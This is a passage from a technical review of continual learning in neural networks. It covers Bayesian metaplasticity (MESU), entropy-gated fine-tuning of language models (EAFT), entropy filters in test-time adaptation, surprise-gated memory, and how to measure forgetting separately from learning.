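The network no longer has the oldest batch, so it can't calculate the division exactly. Bonnet and colleagues instead assume that each of the N batches in the window contributed equally, though they acknowledge that real tasks differ in size and difficulty. This lets them remove one Nth of the accumulated evidence at each step. As a result, old evidence fades gradually instead of disappearing when its batch leaves the window. If nothing renews the evidence from an old task, about 37% of it remains after N further batches and about 5% after 3N.

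Two update rules follow, one for the mean of each weight and one for its standard deviation:

change in μ = −σ² × (slope for μ) + σ² / (N × prior variance) × (prior mean − μ)

change in σ = −(σ² / 2) × (slope for σ) + σ / (2N × prior variance) × (prior variance − σ²)

The first half of each rule is learning and the second is forgetting. To find the slopes, the network draws random weights from its bell curves, calculates the gradient of the loss for each draw, and averages the results.

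The rule for μ has two parts. The first is the step derived earlier, −σ² × slope. The second pulls the mean back toward its starting value, and the pull is weaker for well-determined weights. With a prior variance of 0.04 and a window of 1,000 batches, a weight whose variance is 0.04 moves a thousandth of the way back at each batch, while one whose variance is 0.0004 moves a hundred-thousandth of the way.

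The rule for σ is easier to follow in terms of precision. When the loss is bowl-shaped and the steps are small, it becomes

change in precision = curvature − (precision − prior precision) / N

Each batch adds its curvature to the precision, and forgetting removes 1/N of the precision above its prior level. Under steady training, the two balance when the precision reaches N × curvature + prior precision. Without forgetting, the precision rises indefinitely. The table shows a weight's variance, starting at 0.04, when every batch adds a curvature of 1.

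| Batches seen | Variance without forgetting | Variance with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.00098 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00098 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00098 |

Since the variance is also the learning rate, the network without forgetting gradually loses its ability to learn as it protects old knowledge. This is called catastrophic remembering. It happens even if every update is sensible, because each task adds evidence about weights that later tasks also need, until few uncertain weights remain.

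### Two hundred tasks in a small network

The main test used 200 tasks of Permuted MNIST and a network with only 50 hidden units. Bonnet and colleagues set the window to 300,000 images, or about five tasks. They compared MESU with online EWC, which keeps a running estimate of importance, and with SI. They also tested FOO-VB Diagonal, an earlier Bayesian method that behaves like MESU with an infinite window.

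*Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cottart, Ballet and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 1,000 tasks with 100 hidden units. The table gives the average accuracy on the last five tasks in each experiment. Because the networks differ in size, only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | After 200 tasks | After 1,000 tasks | Needs task boundaries |
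|---|---|---|---|
| MESU | 91.3% | 91.7% | No |
| Online EWC | 88.5% | 81.8% | Yes |
| SI | 87.0% | 74.4% | Yes |
| No forgetting term (FOO-VB Diagonal) | Below 70% | – | No |
| Plain gradient descent | – | 66.6% | No |

The lead over online EWC is modest after 200 tasks and much larger after 1,000. The comparison with FOO-VB Diagonal is more informative, because the two methods differ mainly in the forgetting term. Without that term, FOO-VB Diagonal's accuracy on each newly learned task fell to about 70%, so its weak result reflects difficulty learning new tasks as well as any forgetting of old ones.

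The forgetting term matters more as the number of tasks grows. In *Bayesian Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty*, Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version of the method to train a network on 100 permutations. After ten tasks, the Bayesian method without forgetting remembered slightly better than MESU. After 100 tasks, its accuracy on the ten most recent tasks had dropped by about six points, while MESU still learned almost as well as at the start.

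The measure favours MESU because it scores the last five tasks, and MESU's window covers about five. FOO-VB Diagonal retained more than MESU on average across all 200 tasks. MESU stays plastic by forgetting most of what it learned, which is sensible when old tasks lose their relevance but harmful when they return. Bonnet and colleagues found that narrow networks did best with a window of about five tasks, while wider ones benefited from windows of 20 or more.

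Using one window for the whole network is also crude, because some weights may hold lasting knowledge while others track something that changes quickly. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) presents a method for ordinary networks that learns a separate decay rate for each weight during training. The method consistently beat a single fixed rate in tests on tracking and on classifying streams of data.

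### Vanishing uncertainty

Shrinking variances also make the network underestimate its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. A Bayesian neural network measures this uncertainty by how much its predictions differ across random draws of its weights. If every variance is close to zero, the draws are nearly identical, so the predictions barely differ, even for images unlike any in the training data.

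Bonnet and colleagues demonstrated this by training on the same MNIST digits 1,000 times. Under the method without forgetting, the variances collapsed and the network's uncertainty no longer distinguished digits from pictures of clothing. MESU still separated them almost perfectly. Repetition is a particular problem for a Bayesian learner that treats each pass through the data as new evidence, because after 1,000 passes it is as confident as if it had seen 1,000 times as many images.

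Networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1 have a similar problem, because the probability of each value drifts toward 0 or 1. Cottart and colleagues developed a version of MESU for these networks, and it scored 90.3% on the last five of 1,000 tasks. An earlier Bayesian method for binary weights scored 41.1%, even though the experimenters gave it the starting point of each task.

### Animals and colour photographs

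Another experiment used photographs of five animal families, such as felines, with four species in each. Each task introduced one new species per family, and the network had to name the family. After three tasks, a network trained with MESU was still 93% accurate on the first task, compared with 72% for an ordinary network trained with plain gradient descent. It also scored 74% on the species it had not yet seen, compared with 65% for the ordinary network. Bonnet and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with different species.

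The result is encouraging, but the two networks differed in more than the gate. MESU's network was Bayesian, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a Bayesian network forgot less than an ordinary one on Split MNIST even without a gate (6.5 points compared with 9.2). Both networks also received features from an image network that had already finished training, so the features themselves could not change.

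The test on colour photographs is harder in that the whole network learned from scratch. The network had four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and two further layers. It learned CIFAR-10 and then ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100. MESU had a higher average accuracy than EWC, SI and Adam, and beat EWC and SI on eight of the 11 tasks.

The experimenters then divided each task into as many as 16 parts. The network trained on the first part of every task, then the second, and so on. EWC and SI deteriorated sharply because they treated the end of each part as the end of a task. Adam improved, since mixing tasks resembles ordinary training, but MESU still beat it by 2 to 17 points. This is the best evidence that a continuously updated variance works better in practice than importance scores that depend on task boundaries.

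However, each task had its own ten outputs, which makes this the easier, task-incremental setting. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. During training, Bonnet and colleagues drew eight to ten sets of weights for each update and ran the network once with each set. Prediction requires several draws too.

### The Bayesian synapse

MESU closely resembles a theory of real synapses, the connections between neurons. Laurence Aitchison and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a synapse keeps track of both its best estimate of its strength and its uncertainty about that estimate. As Bonnet and colleagues present it, the theory has two rules:

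change in μ = −(σ² / feedback variance) × input × feedback − (μ − prior mean) / τ

change in σ² = −(σ⁴ / feedback variance) × input² − 2 × (σ² − prior variance) / τ

The input is the sending neuron's activity, and the feedback specifies how the synapse's strength should be corrected. The constant τ determines how quickly old information fades. As in MESU, a synapse changes more when its strength is more uncertain. Frequent input reduces the variance, which drifts back toward its prior value during long silences. A busy synapse should therefore learn more slowly than a quiet one. According to Bonnet and colleagues, the theory's predictions agree with some measurements of how synapses change.

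Weight uncertainty is a local signal, so each synapse would have to store its own variance. The neuromodulators acetylcholine and noradrenaline reach many synapses at once and can't deliver a different value to each. MESU's success therefore doesn't support Yu and Dayan's theory or any other account of what those chemicals signal.

A broadcast signal and local variances could still work together, with the broadcast signal speeding up learning after a change and the variances determining which connections change most. In the two-weight network, multiplying both learning rates by the same moderate factor would leave their ratio at 100, so training on B would reach the same weights sooner. In a large network with fewer free weights, raising the learning rates this way would also do more damage to performance on old tasks.

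### Why better inference may not prevent forgetting

In theory, a Bayesian network shouldn't forget, because under Bayes' rule, using its weight distribution after task A as the prior for task B gives the same result as training on both tasks together. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tested whether more accurate inference would bring real networks closer to this ideal.

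Kessler and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the correct distribution over weights if it runs long enough. Their network had ten hidden units and learned five tasks in turn, each of which required separating two kinds of points on a plane. After each task, they fitted a mixture of bell curves to the sampled weights and used it as the prior for the next task. The network still forgot earlier tasks and did little better than with a simpler method that gave every weight an independent bell curve, although it solved all five perfectly when trained on them together. With the simpler method, the network retained clearly more when each task had its own outputs, so they attribute that retention to the outputs rather than to the weights' variances.

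They trace the error to the fitted mixture, which assigned almost no probability to some weights that later tasks needed. Although the sampling was nearly exact, the network therefore carried forward an inaccurate belief. This supports the reply that the experiment shows how hard it is to pass on a belief about thousands of possible weight combinations, but does not refute the theory itself.

Methods such as MESU and EWC simplify this belief much further by treating the weights as independent. In the two-weight network, such a method protects task A when A is learned first but fails when task B is learned first. Suppose the network starts at (0, 0) and learns B, so that both weights reach −0.5. B's data determine only the sum of the weights, which must be −1. An exact belief would allow w₁ to rise as long as w₂ fell by the same amount, and training on A would then lead to 1 and −2, which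 solves both tasks. With an independent variance for each weight, A's input (1, 0) moves only w₁, so every gain on A causes an equal loss on B.

Kessler and colleagues also show that exact inference can forget if the model can't represent both tasks. In their example, a learner estimates a single number. After 110 observations around −1 and another 110 around 1, its estimate ends near 0 and fits neither task. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it ends near 0.82. A forgetting window would only move the estimate closer to 1. The learner needs a second estimate, much as Barry and Gerstner's network needed a second module.

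The Permuted MNIST results partly answer the claim about outputs, because all tasks there share the same ten outputs and MESU remembered about five tasks at a time without being told when the task changed. But every task in that benchmark contains all ten digits, and the objection is stronger when the classes arrive in sequence. On class-incremental Split MNIST, Kessler and colleagues report 33.0% for a standard Bayesian method and 93.7% for their alternative, which stores 200 examples per task and represents each class by its average features.

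Researchers are still developing methods that update a belief about the weights from one task to the next, as in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025).

### Larger models

Storing a variance for every weight in a language model and drawing several sets of weights at each step would take a lot of memory and computation. Recent work avoids much of this by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Only the added weights need variances. *BaLoRA* (2026) treats some of them as random during training but uses their means for prediction, so the finished model is no slower than one with ordinary LoRA.

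Most of this work aims to make a model's confidence more reliable. On a set of science questions, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) raised accuracy from 77.7% to 81.6% and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.8 to 5.7 points. These results don't measure whether a model keeps its older skills.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates the curvature for each added weight and, like EWC, penalizes changes to weights with high curvature. When a model learned mathematical reasoning, the penalty preserved more of its earlier ability for the same amount of new learning. This result supports using curvature to decide which weights to protect in a large model, but the method uses a penalty rather than a separate learning rate for each weight. C2N, the laboratory of MESU's developers, names low-power devices as its next step, where electronic components with naturally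 random behaviour could sample the weights efficiently.

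## Prediction entropy as a gate on single training examples

A gate on training examples limits how much each example, or each token of text, can change a model's weights, but leaves every weight free to change. Such gates suit language models because they can use the probabilities a model already calculates, without storing a variance for every weight. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) uses predictive entropy to reduce how much a model learns from a token when its prediction was confident. In its developers' tests, the gate reduced forgetting with little loss of new learning. However, it treats wrong labels and facts that have changed in the same way.

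### How one new text can damage other knowledge

At each position in a training text, a language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is the surprise (negative log probability) of the target, the token that actually comes next. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope of this loss with respect to the target's score as the target's probability minus 1. Training therefore pushes the target's score up with a strength of 0.1 if the model gave the target a probability of 90%, and 0.98 if it gave 2%. It pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability. Ordinary fine-tuning thus makes its strongest corrections where the text contradicts the model's predictions. Because the same weights produce all the model's predictions, these corrections can also change its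 predictions on other text.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained language models on 1,320 mostly odd passages, one at a time, and found that what a model learned from a passage could leak into unrelated contexts. After learning a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also named vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. This leakage was common when the model had given the passage's key word, such as "vermilion", a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and there was very little of it above that threshold. The word's probability predicted leakage more reliably than the seven other measurements taken before training, which included the entropy at that word.

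Li and colleagues point out that a model can give the target a low probability for two reasons. It may be unsure, in which case the target probably carries new information, or it may be confident in another sensible answer, in which case the target may be an error. Ordinary fine-tuning corrects the model strongly in both cases.

### Multiplying the loss by entropy

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a confident conflict. The model's entropy is low, and so is the probability of the target. Their illustration is a model that expects the word "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". They found a cluster of such tokens in text from outside sources, but not in text that the model had generated itself. EAFT reduces their influence by multiplying each token's loss by a weight:

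weight = entropy of the 20 most probable tokens / ln 20

The largest possible entropy for 20 candidates is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. Using 20 candidates instead of the whole vocabulary saves memory and hardly changes the result.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 98% and the target token the remaining 2%. The target's loss is 3.91, but the entropy is only 0.098, so the weight is 0.033 and the weighted loss is about 0.13. If the model instead gives five tokens 20% each, and one of them is the target, the loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.54, so the weighted loss is about 0.86. In ordinary fine-tuning, the first target's loss is more than twice the second's, but with the gate it is only about a seventh as large.

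Entropy also distinguishes cases with the same surprise. Suppose the target again has a probability of 2%, but 19 other tokens share the remaining 98% equally. The loss is still 3.91, but the weight is almost 1, about 30 times its value in the confident conflict.

Other methods weight these tokens very differently. DFT, which Diao and colleagues used for comparison, multiplies the loss by the target's probability. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most weight to targets of middling probability, because discounting every unlikely token also suppresses behaviour the model has yet to learn. RankTuner, from *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares the target's rank among the candidates with the rank expected given the model's uncertainty. Only the relative weights within a row matter here, since the learning rate can rescale a whole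 row.

| Method | 98% on another token, target 2% | Five tokens at 20% each | Target 2%, 19 others share the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| InfoSFT | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| EAFT | 0.03 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| RankTuner, general tasks | 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| RankTuner, mathematics | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

RankTuner's general version does the opposite of EAFT and learns most from the confident conflict. For mathematics, however, Yu and colleagues first multiply by the target's probability, which gives the conflict less weight than the five-way tie. Their good results in mathematics therefore don't support learning most from confident conflicts.

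Diao and colleagues argue that these conflicts do damage because they produce very large gradients. At the model's output, the difference is modest: the gradient on the scores has a Euclidean norm of 1.39 for the confident conflict and 1.01 for the case with 19 competitors. Gradients deeper in the network may differ more, but the evidence for the gate is mainly experimental.

### How well the gate worked

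Diao and colleagues first tried a hard gate that ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. Forgetting nearly disappeared.

They then trained three models on 19,000 solutions to mathematics problems, which a larger model had written and which all had correct answers. The table shows the average score on three mathematics tests, with the change in the average score on three general tests in brackets. The general tests cover knowledge, following instructions and working out what Chinese pronouns refer to. The KL penalty, a standard remedy, adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the original model.

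| Model | Mathematics before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | KL penalty | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 (−4.6) | 69.0 (−1.5) | 69.3 (−1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 (−3.2) | 53.6 (−3.9) | 65.5 (−1.1) |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 (−6.0) | 36.7 (−6.1) | 39.4 (−3.9) |

The Qwen3-4B result is weak evidence, even though it looks the best, because the model had so little to learn. Its gain of 1.1 points in mathematics equals one extra problem on one of the two 30-question competition tests. Most of the forgetting also came from the Chinese pronoun test, where ordinary fine-tuning cut the score from 85.2 to 74.5 and EAFT cut it to 83.7. The Qwen2.5-32B result is better evidence, because the model gained more than 20 points with either method and forgot about a third as much with the gate as without it. On GLM4-9B, the gate prevented only about a third of the forgetting.

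The KL penalty did almost as well as EAFT on the smallest model but blocked more than half of the gain on the largest. Diao and colleagues report results for only one strength of this penalty, so a weaker one might have done better on the larger models. EAFT has the practical advantage of not needing a copy of the original model during training.

A second hard gate dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of the target's probability. It also prevented forgetting, but it cut Qwen3-4B's mathematics score to 65.6, below its score before any training. Diao and colleagues conclude that confident conflicts contain something the model needs for the new task. They may be right, but the gate also removed tokens the model had predicted correctly, so the lower score could come from losing either those tokens or the confident conflicts. Models trained with soft gates of several shapes,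 including the square and the cube of the weight, all forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit evidently doesn't depend on the exact formula.

In medicine, a model trained with EAFT scored about the same as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning (73.7 compared with 73.6), and its score on the general tests dropped by 1.6 points instead of 4.8. When a model was trained to use software tools, EAFT reduced the drop on the general tests from 6.3 points to 3.6, but it also reduced the gain on the new task from 0.9 points to 0.3.

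All the methods used the same learning rate and ran for ten passes through the data. Diao and colleagues did not check whether ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would also have reduced forgetting, and a result from Joshi and colleagues suggests it might have. They revisited a published case in which a Llama model forgot badly while learning to answer general-knowledge questions from text written by others. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model learned as much as one trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, and forgot essentially nothing. Conflicts with outside text may contribute to forgetting, but large update steps seem to matter at least as much.

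### Tests by other groups

Three papers on rival methods include EAFT as a baseline, and in all three it scores close to ordinary fine-tuning on the trained task. When Li and colleagues trained three models on mathematics, EAFT's mathematics scores were within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning's, and its general scores were 0.2 to 1.0 points higher. This was a weak test of forgetting because ordinary fine-tuning had raised the general scores of all three models. Yu and colleagues found a clearer benefit on science questions that differed from the training data, where EAFT scored 48.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 42.3%.

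*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result for EAFT. It used Qwen3-4B, a model that Diao and colleagues had also used. Training on programming exercises lowered the model's average score on programming tests from 51.8 to 43.9 without EAFT, and to 44.8 with it. The gate therefore prevented less than one point of the roughly eight-point loss.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from computing the gate with the model that is being trained. Their method weights each token by the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gave it, and training with this method gave a score of 55.3 on the same tests. They also tested entropy by training a model on medical questions, using only the half of the tokens with the highest entropy. The model scored 31.0 when they measured entropy in the model being trained and 33.9 when they measured it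 in the frozen copy. Training on every token gave 33.4.

Diao and colleagues see the changing gate as an advantage because it responds if the model becomes overconfident about something false during training. But it responds by reducing the loss at that point, which weakens the correction if the training text contradicts the false belief.

*Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also takes the original model as its reference, but uses entropy to control replay. It adjusts the weight of replayed data in proportion to how far the model's output entropy has moved from its level before fine-tuning. Entropy serves as a warning of forgetting that takes little compute, and the gate acts on the old examples instead of the new ones.

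### A wrong label and a changed fact

Under EAFT, a confident learner learns least from an example that strongly contradicts it, whereas in the noradrenaline account the unexpected uncertainty would make it learn more. Under the confidence-corrected surprise of Faraji and colleagues, a confident learner would also change more. Diao and colleagues don't derive EAFT from neuroscience, so the difference isn't a failed attempt to imitate the brain.

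Suppose a model assigns 98% probability to the correct capital of a country, and a training text names another city by mistake. EAFT sensibly gives the mistake a weight of 0.033. A policy that raised the learning rate would teach the model the error, and the larger step could also damage other knowledge.

The gate protects only against errors that contradict something the model already knows. If the model is split evenly among five cities and the text names a wrong one, the error gets a weight of 0.54. Yu and colleagues tested a related kind of noise by inserting an irrelevant sentence into a tenth of 1,000 mathematics solutions. They ranked all the tokens by entropy, and the top tenth contained 55% of the inserted tokens. An entropy gate would therefore give much of this noise more weight than the mathematics around it. Diao and colleagues describe high entropy as epistemic uncertainty,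 but entropy alone can't show that the uncertainty is epistemic.

Now suppose the text is right because the country has moved its capital. The noradrenaline policy would learn the new city quickly, while EAFT would again give it a weight of 0.033 and largely preserve the outdated answer. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using the method to correct outdated facts. The problem may be common, because facts are often expressed in low-entropy tokens, to which EAFT gives little weight. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that these tokens are often nouns and numbers, whereas high-entropy tokens tend to be connecting words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Because EAFT favours connecting words, it may suit training in mathematical reasoning better than training on news.

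When a name is invented rather than changed, the model has no confident existing answer for training to overwrite. EAFT might therefore do better on invented authors than the token gates that Prashant and colleagues tried on them, provided that the model doesn't guess the names confidently.

Learning a changed fact quickly can damage a model's other knowledge. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught GPT-family models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. The models mostly kept the earlier facts when the later ones were new, but when the later ones contradicted what a model had learned, it also lost much of its unrelated knowledge. These were small, older models, but the result supports Diao and colleagues' view that contradictions cause most of the damage. Simply raising the learning rate after a contradiction is therefore dangerous, even when the new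 fact is true.

As with the lever whose rule might have reversed, a single surprise usually isn't enough to determine which policy is right. Suppose that 1% of capitals have moved since training, that 2% of texts name the wrong capital, and that in both cases the city named is equally likely to be any of ten others. After one text names a new city, the probability that the capital has moved there is about a third. After a second, independent text names the same city, the probability is above 99%. EAFT evaluates each token separately, so it doesn't take into account whether texts agree.

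Repetition opens the gate a little. If training raised the new city's probability from 2% to 20%, the weight would rise from 0.033 to 0.17. But ten passes over one mistaken text would have the same effect as ten texts that agree. In practice the gate seems to open slowly, if at all, since Diao and colleagues found that the loss on low-entropy tokens stayed roughly level throughout training.

Clemente and colleagues suggest a way to avoid deciding in advance whether to learn more or less from contradictory facts. They point out that when astronomers reclassified Pluto, people remembered both classifications and when each applied. They also found that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity and gradients to sort facts into new, familiar and contradictory ones. A system could use such a detector to set contradictions aside for checking.

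### Filters for data without labels

In test-time adaptation, a model keeps learning after release from inputs that have no labels, such as when an image classifier has to adjust to fog. Many test-time adaptation methods use entropy in the opposite way to EAFT, favoring inputs with low-entropy predictions over those with high-entropy ones.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Tent, a method that adjusts the layers that rescale signals inside a network to reduce the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions on new inputs. Tent uses entropy as the training objective, not as a gate. Lowering entropy usually pushes the classifier further toward its first guess, even if that guess is wrong. Later methods, including EATA, SAR and DeYO, therefore select or reweight the inputs used for learning. The usual rule, which *POEM* (2025) sets out, is to learn from an input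 only if the entropy of its prediction is at or below a fixed threshold. An input would typically pass if the classifier gave one class a 98% probability, but not if it rated five classes equally likely.

Both designs treat confidence as a sign that the model is right. EAFT gives less weight to a label when the model is confident, because the label may contradict the prediction. Test-time adaptation uses the model's own predictions in place of labels, so it learns from the confident ones.

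However, confident predictions are often wrong in unfamiliar conditions. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The filter let through 28% of the test images, but the classifier had predicted only 15% of the whole test set correctly, so at most just over half of the images it learned from were labelled correctly. The filter also excludes useful images. *POEM* looks for images whose entropy starts above the threshold and falls below it once the model has adapted to others. *SPARNet* (2025) trains on the high-entropy images as well, but uses a task for them that doesn't depend on the predicted class, and adds a separate safeguard against forgetting.

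A second check can catch some confident mistakes. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) keeps the entropy threshold and also cuts each image into patches and shuffles them. If the predicted class remains almost as probable after shuffling, the method skips the image, because the classifier probably wasn't relying on the object's shape.

Choosing which model should supply the entropy is harder in test-time adaptation than in fine-tuning. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) reports that a filter based on the adapting model was accurate for about 300 batches, then deteriorated as errors accumulated. A model with no knowledge of the new conditions also worked poorly, because it gave low confidence to many images from known classes. The paper instead uses a running average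 of the adapting model, which changes more slowly. In fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues found that the frozen original model worked better than a running average. The labels in fine-tuning supply the new knowledge, so it matters less whether the gating model has it.

### Writing surprising inputs to memory

Other methods open the gate when surprise is high, as the noradrenaline account would suggest. They avoid much of the danger by storing the new information outside the model's main weights.

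*Titans* (2025) describes a language model that contains a small network used as memory. The memory's weights change while the model reads. The model uses the gradient to measure surprise, so a more surprising input changes the memory more. Momentum carries the surprise forward, because an important event may stop being surprising after its first few words. Each input can also affect how much surprise counts and how quickly it fades. *ATLAS* (2025) measures surprise over a stretch of text instead of at one token, and *Mela* (2026) also uses the gradient to measure surprise.

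These memories can still overwrite their own contents while the model reads. But *ATLAS* notes that typically nothing carries over to a new context once the memory has been cleared, so no statement in a document, true or false, can permanently change the model.

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) describes a system designed for lasting memory. When surprise is high, a hard gate writes the input to a separate store, and the system never overwrites an entry. A slower network later learns from the store through replay. The paper argues that continually updated weights will lose any memory that is no longer rewritten, even if a penalty protects the weights, whereas an untouched entry can't fade. The design resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus and the cortex. It also resembles networks that create a new category when an input matches no stored template.

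*Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) applies this kind of gate to tracking who is speaking in a conversation. In the earlier system it builds on, a new input had a higher surprise score than a familiar one in 96.6% of random pairs. However, replaying only recent entries gave worse results than no replay. The gate controls what enters the store, but the slow network's retention depends on what the system replays.

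A store of this kind could keep both the old capital and the new one. It would also keep the mistaken text as one entry among many, so the system would need dates or agreement between sources to choose an answer. A source of pure noise would be a bigger problem, because every input from it is new and would be stored.

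## How to tell less forgetting apart from less learning

A network that stops learning forgets nothing, so any gate that holds back updates can reduce forgetting, whatever signal controls it. The reduction is an advantage only if the network still learns the new tasks, and checking this takes more than one measure of performance. Showing that the uncertainty signal caused the reduction also takes control experiments that most papers on these gates leave out.

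### Measuring retention and learning separately

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed testing a network on every task each time it finishes training on one. Most of the usual measures of learning and forgetting come from the resulting grid of accuracies.

Suppose learner X's accuracy on task A falls from 95% to 90% while it learns task B, and it reaches 70% on B. Learner Y's accuracy on A falls from 95% to 80%, and it reaches 95% on B. During this training, X's accuracy on A never drops below 88%, while Y's drops to 40% before recovering to 80%.

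| Measure | How to calculate it | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-task accuracy | Accuracy on each task just after learning it, averaged | 82.5% | 95% |
| Backward transfer | Final accuracy minus accuracy just after learning, averaged over all tasks but the last | −5 points | −15 points |
| Final average accuracy | Accuracy on every task at the end, averaged | 80% | 87.5% |
| Worst accuracy during training | Lowest accuracy on each earlier task after learning it, averaged | 88% | 40% |

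X forgets a third as much as Y but has a lower final average. X would be the better choice only if task A mattered at least 2.5 times as much as task B. A third learner that froze after task A and guessed between two answers on task B would forget nothing, so its backward transfer would be 0, but its final average would be 72.5%.

For T tasks, the first three measures obey an exact relation:

final average = new-task accuracy + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

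For X this gives 82.5 − 2.5 = 80. The relation is useful because many papers report only two of the three quantities. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) reports all three.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results show that backward transfer can be misleading by itself. When they trained a plain network on 20 tasks of rotated digits, it lost 8 points of accuracy per task with one pass through each task's data and 40 with five passes. By the formula, its new-task accuracy was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five, so much of the apparent protection came from learning less. With one pass, EWC lost 19 points, more than twice the plain network's loss, but it learned each task to about 73% and its final accuracy was slightly higher, at 55% compared with 53%. Similarly, when Diao and colleagues dropped all low-entropy tokens, they prevented forgetting but left the model worse at mathematics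 than before training.

Measuring forgetting in percentage points also makes a learner that learned less seem to forget less, since a task learned to 20% accuracy can't lose more than 20 points. Łapacz and colleagues therefore divide each drop in accuracy by the accuracy before the drop.

The worst accuracy matters most for a system that people use while it learns. De Lange and colleagues combine it with accuracy on the current task, giving every task equal weight. On this measure X scores 79% and Y 67.5%, which reverses their order. Replay scored 4.1% on De Lange and colleagues' benchmark of 20 image tasks, an eighth of its final average accuracy. Testing every 1,000 updates instead of every update raised that score to 7.1%, so scores are comparable only between methods tested equally often.

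### Controls for the uncertainty signal

Even if a gated network learns more and forgets less than one trained without a gate, the improvement may come from something other than the uncertainty the gate measures.

When a gated agent forgets less, the simplest alternative explanation is a lower learning rate, so a gate whose multiplier averages 0.6 should be compared with a constant multiplier of 0.6. This comparison is still not quite fair if the gate tends to close on steep gradients. For example, if half the examples have a gradient of 1 and half a gradient of 3, and the gate multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.2, its multiplier averages 0.6. But its average step is 0.8 times the learning rate, compared with 1.2 times under the constant. A constant of 0.4 would match the gate's average step. Testing a range of constants is safest.

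Shuffling keeps the gate's values but breaks their link with uncertainty. For a gate that scales learning across the whole network, the experimenter records the multiplier at every update and trains a second network with the same values in random order. If the second network does as well as the first, the timing of the values didn't matter. Many gates drift downward during training, like an ordinary learning-rate schedule. Shuffling only within short blocks preserves that drift and so tests the finer timing separately.

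To test a gate on individual weights, the experimenter shuffles the gate's values among the weights of each layer. In the two-weight network, w₁ moved at a hundredth of the rate of w₂, and training on B left the output on A at 0.98. Swapping the two rates keeps their average the same, but the output on A falls to −0.98. A gate that slows the right weights should do much worse after shuffling. If a gate does about as well as before, it was probably just slowing learning across the whole network.

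Another control is to drive the gate with the loss alone. Loss and uncertainty often rise together, and training calculates the loss anyway, so a variance or an ensemble is worth the extra computation only if it adds something the loss doesn't provide. The schedule of Prashant and colleagues would serve as a comparison. Varying what the signal acts on also helps. For example, one version of NGM-SGD used entropy only to set the learning rate and had a larger stability gap.

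Equal tuning matters because the best of many noisy results looks good by luck. If 15 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will beat the average by about 3.5 points. Each method should get the same number of trials and the same selection measure, and the chosen settings should be rerun with new random seeds.

A fair comparison gives replay the same memory and computing time as the gate. A network with 500,000 weights that stores a four-byte variance for each one needs 2 extra megabytes, which would hold about 2,550 uncompressed MNIST digits or 650 small colour photographs. In van de Ven and colleagues' comparison, replay with only 1,000 stored digits did well in the hardest setting. Memory size makes a large difference. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, GEM, stores old examples and alters any update that would raise the loss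 on them. Its accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 rose from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 65.4% with 5,120.

*Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) recommends plotting accuracy against running time for many settings of each method. The paper's replay method, which trains a generator to imitate old digits, reached 96% accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST in about 52 minutes, and a quicker version reached 90% in about 10 minutes.

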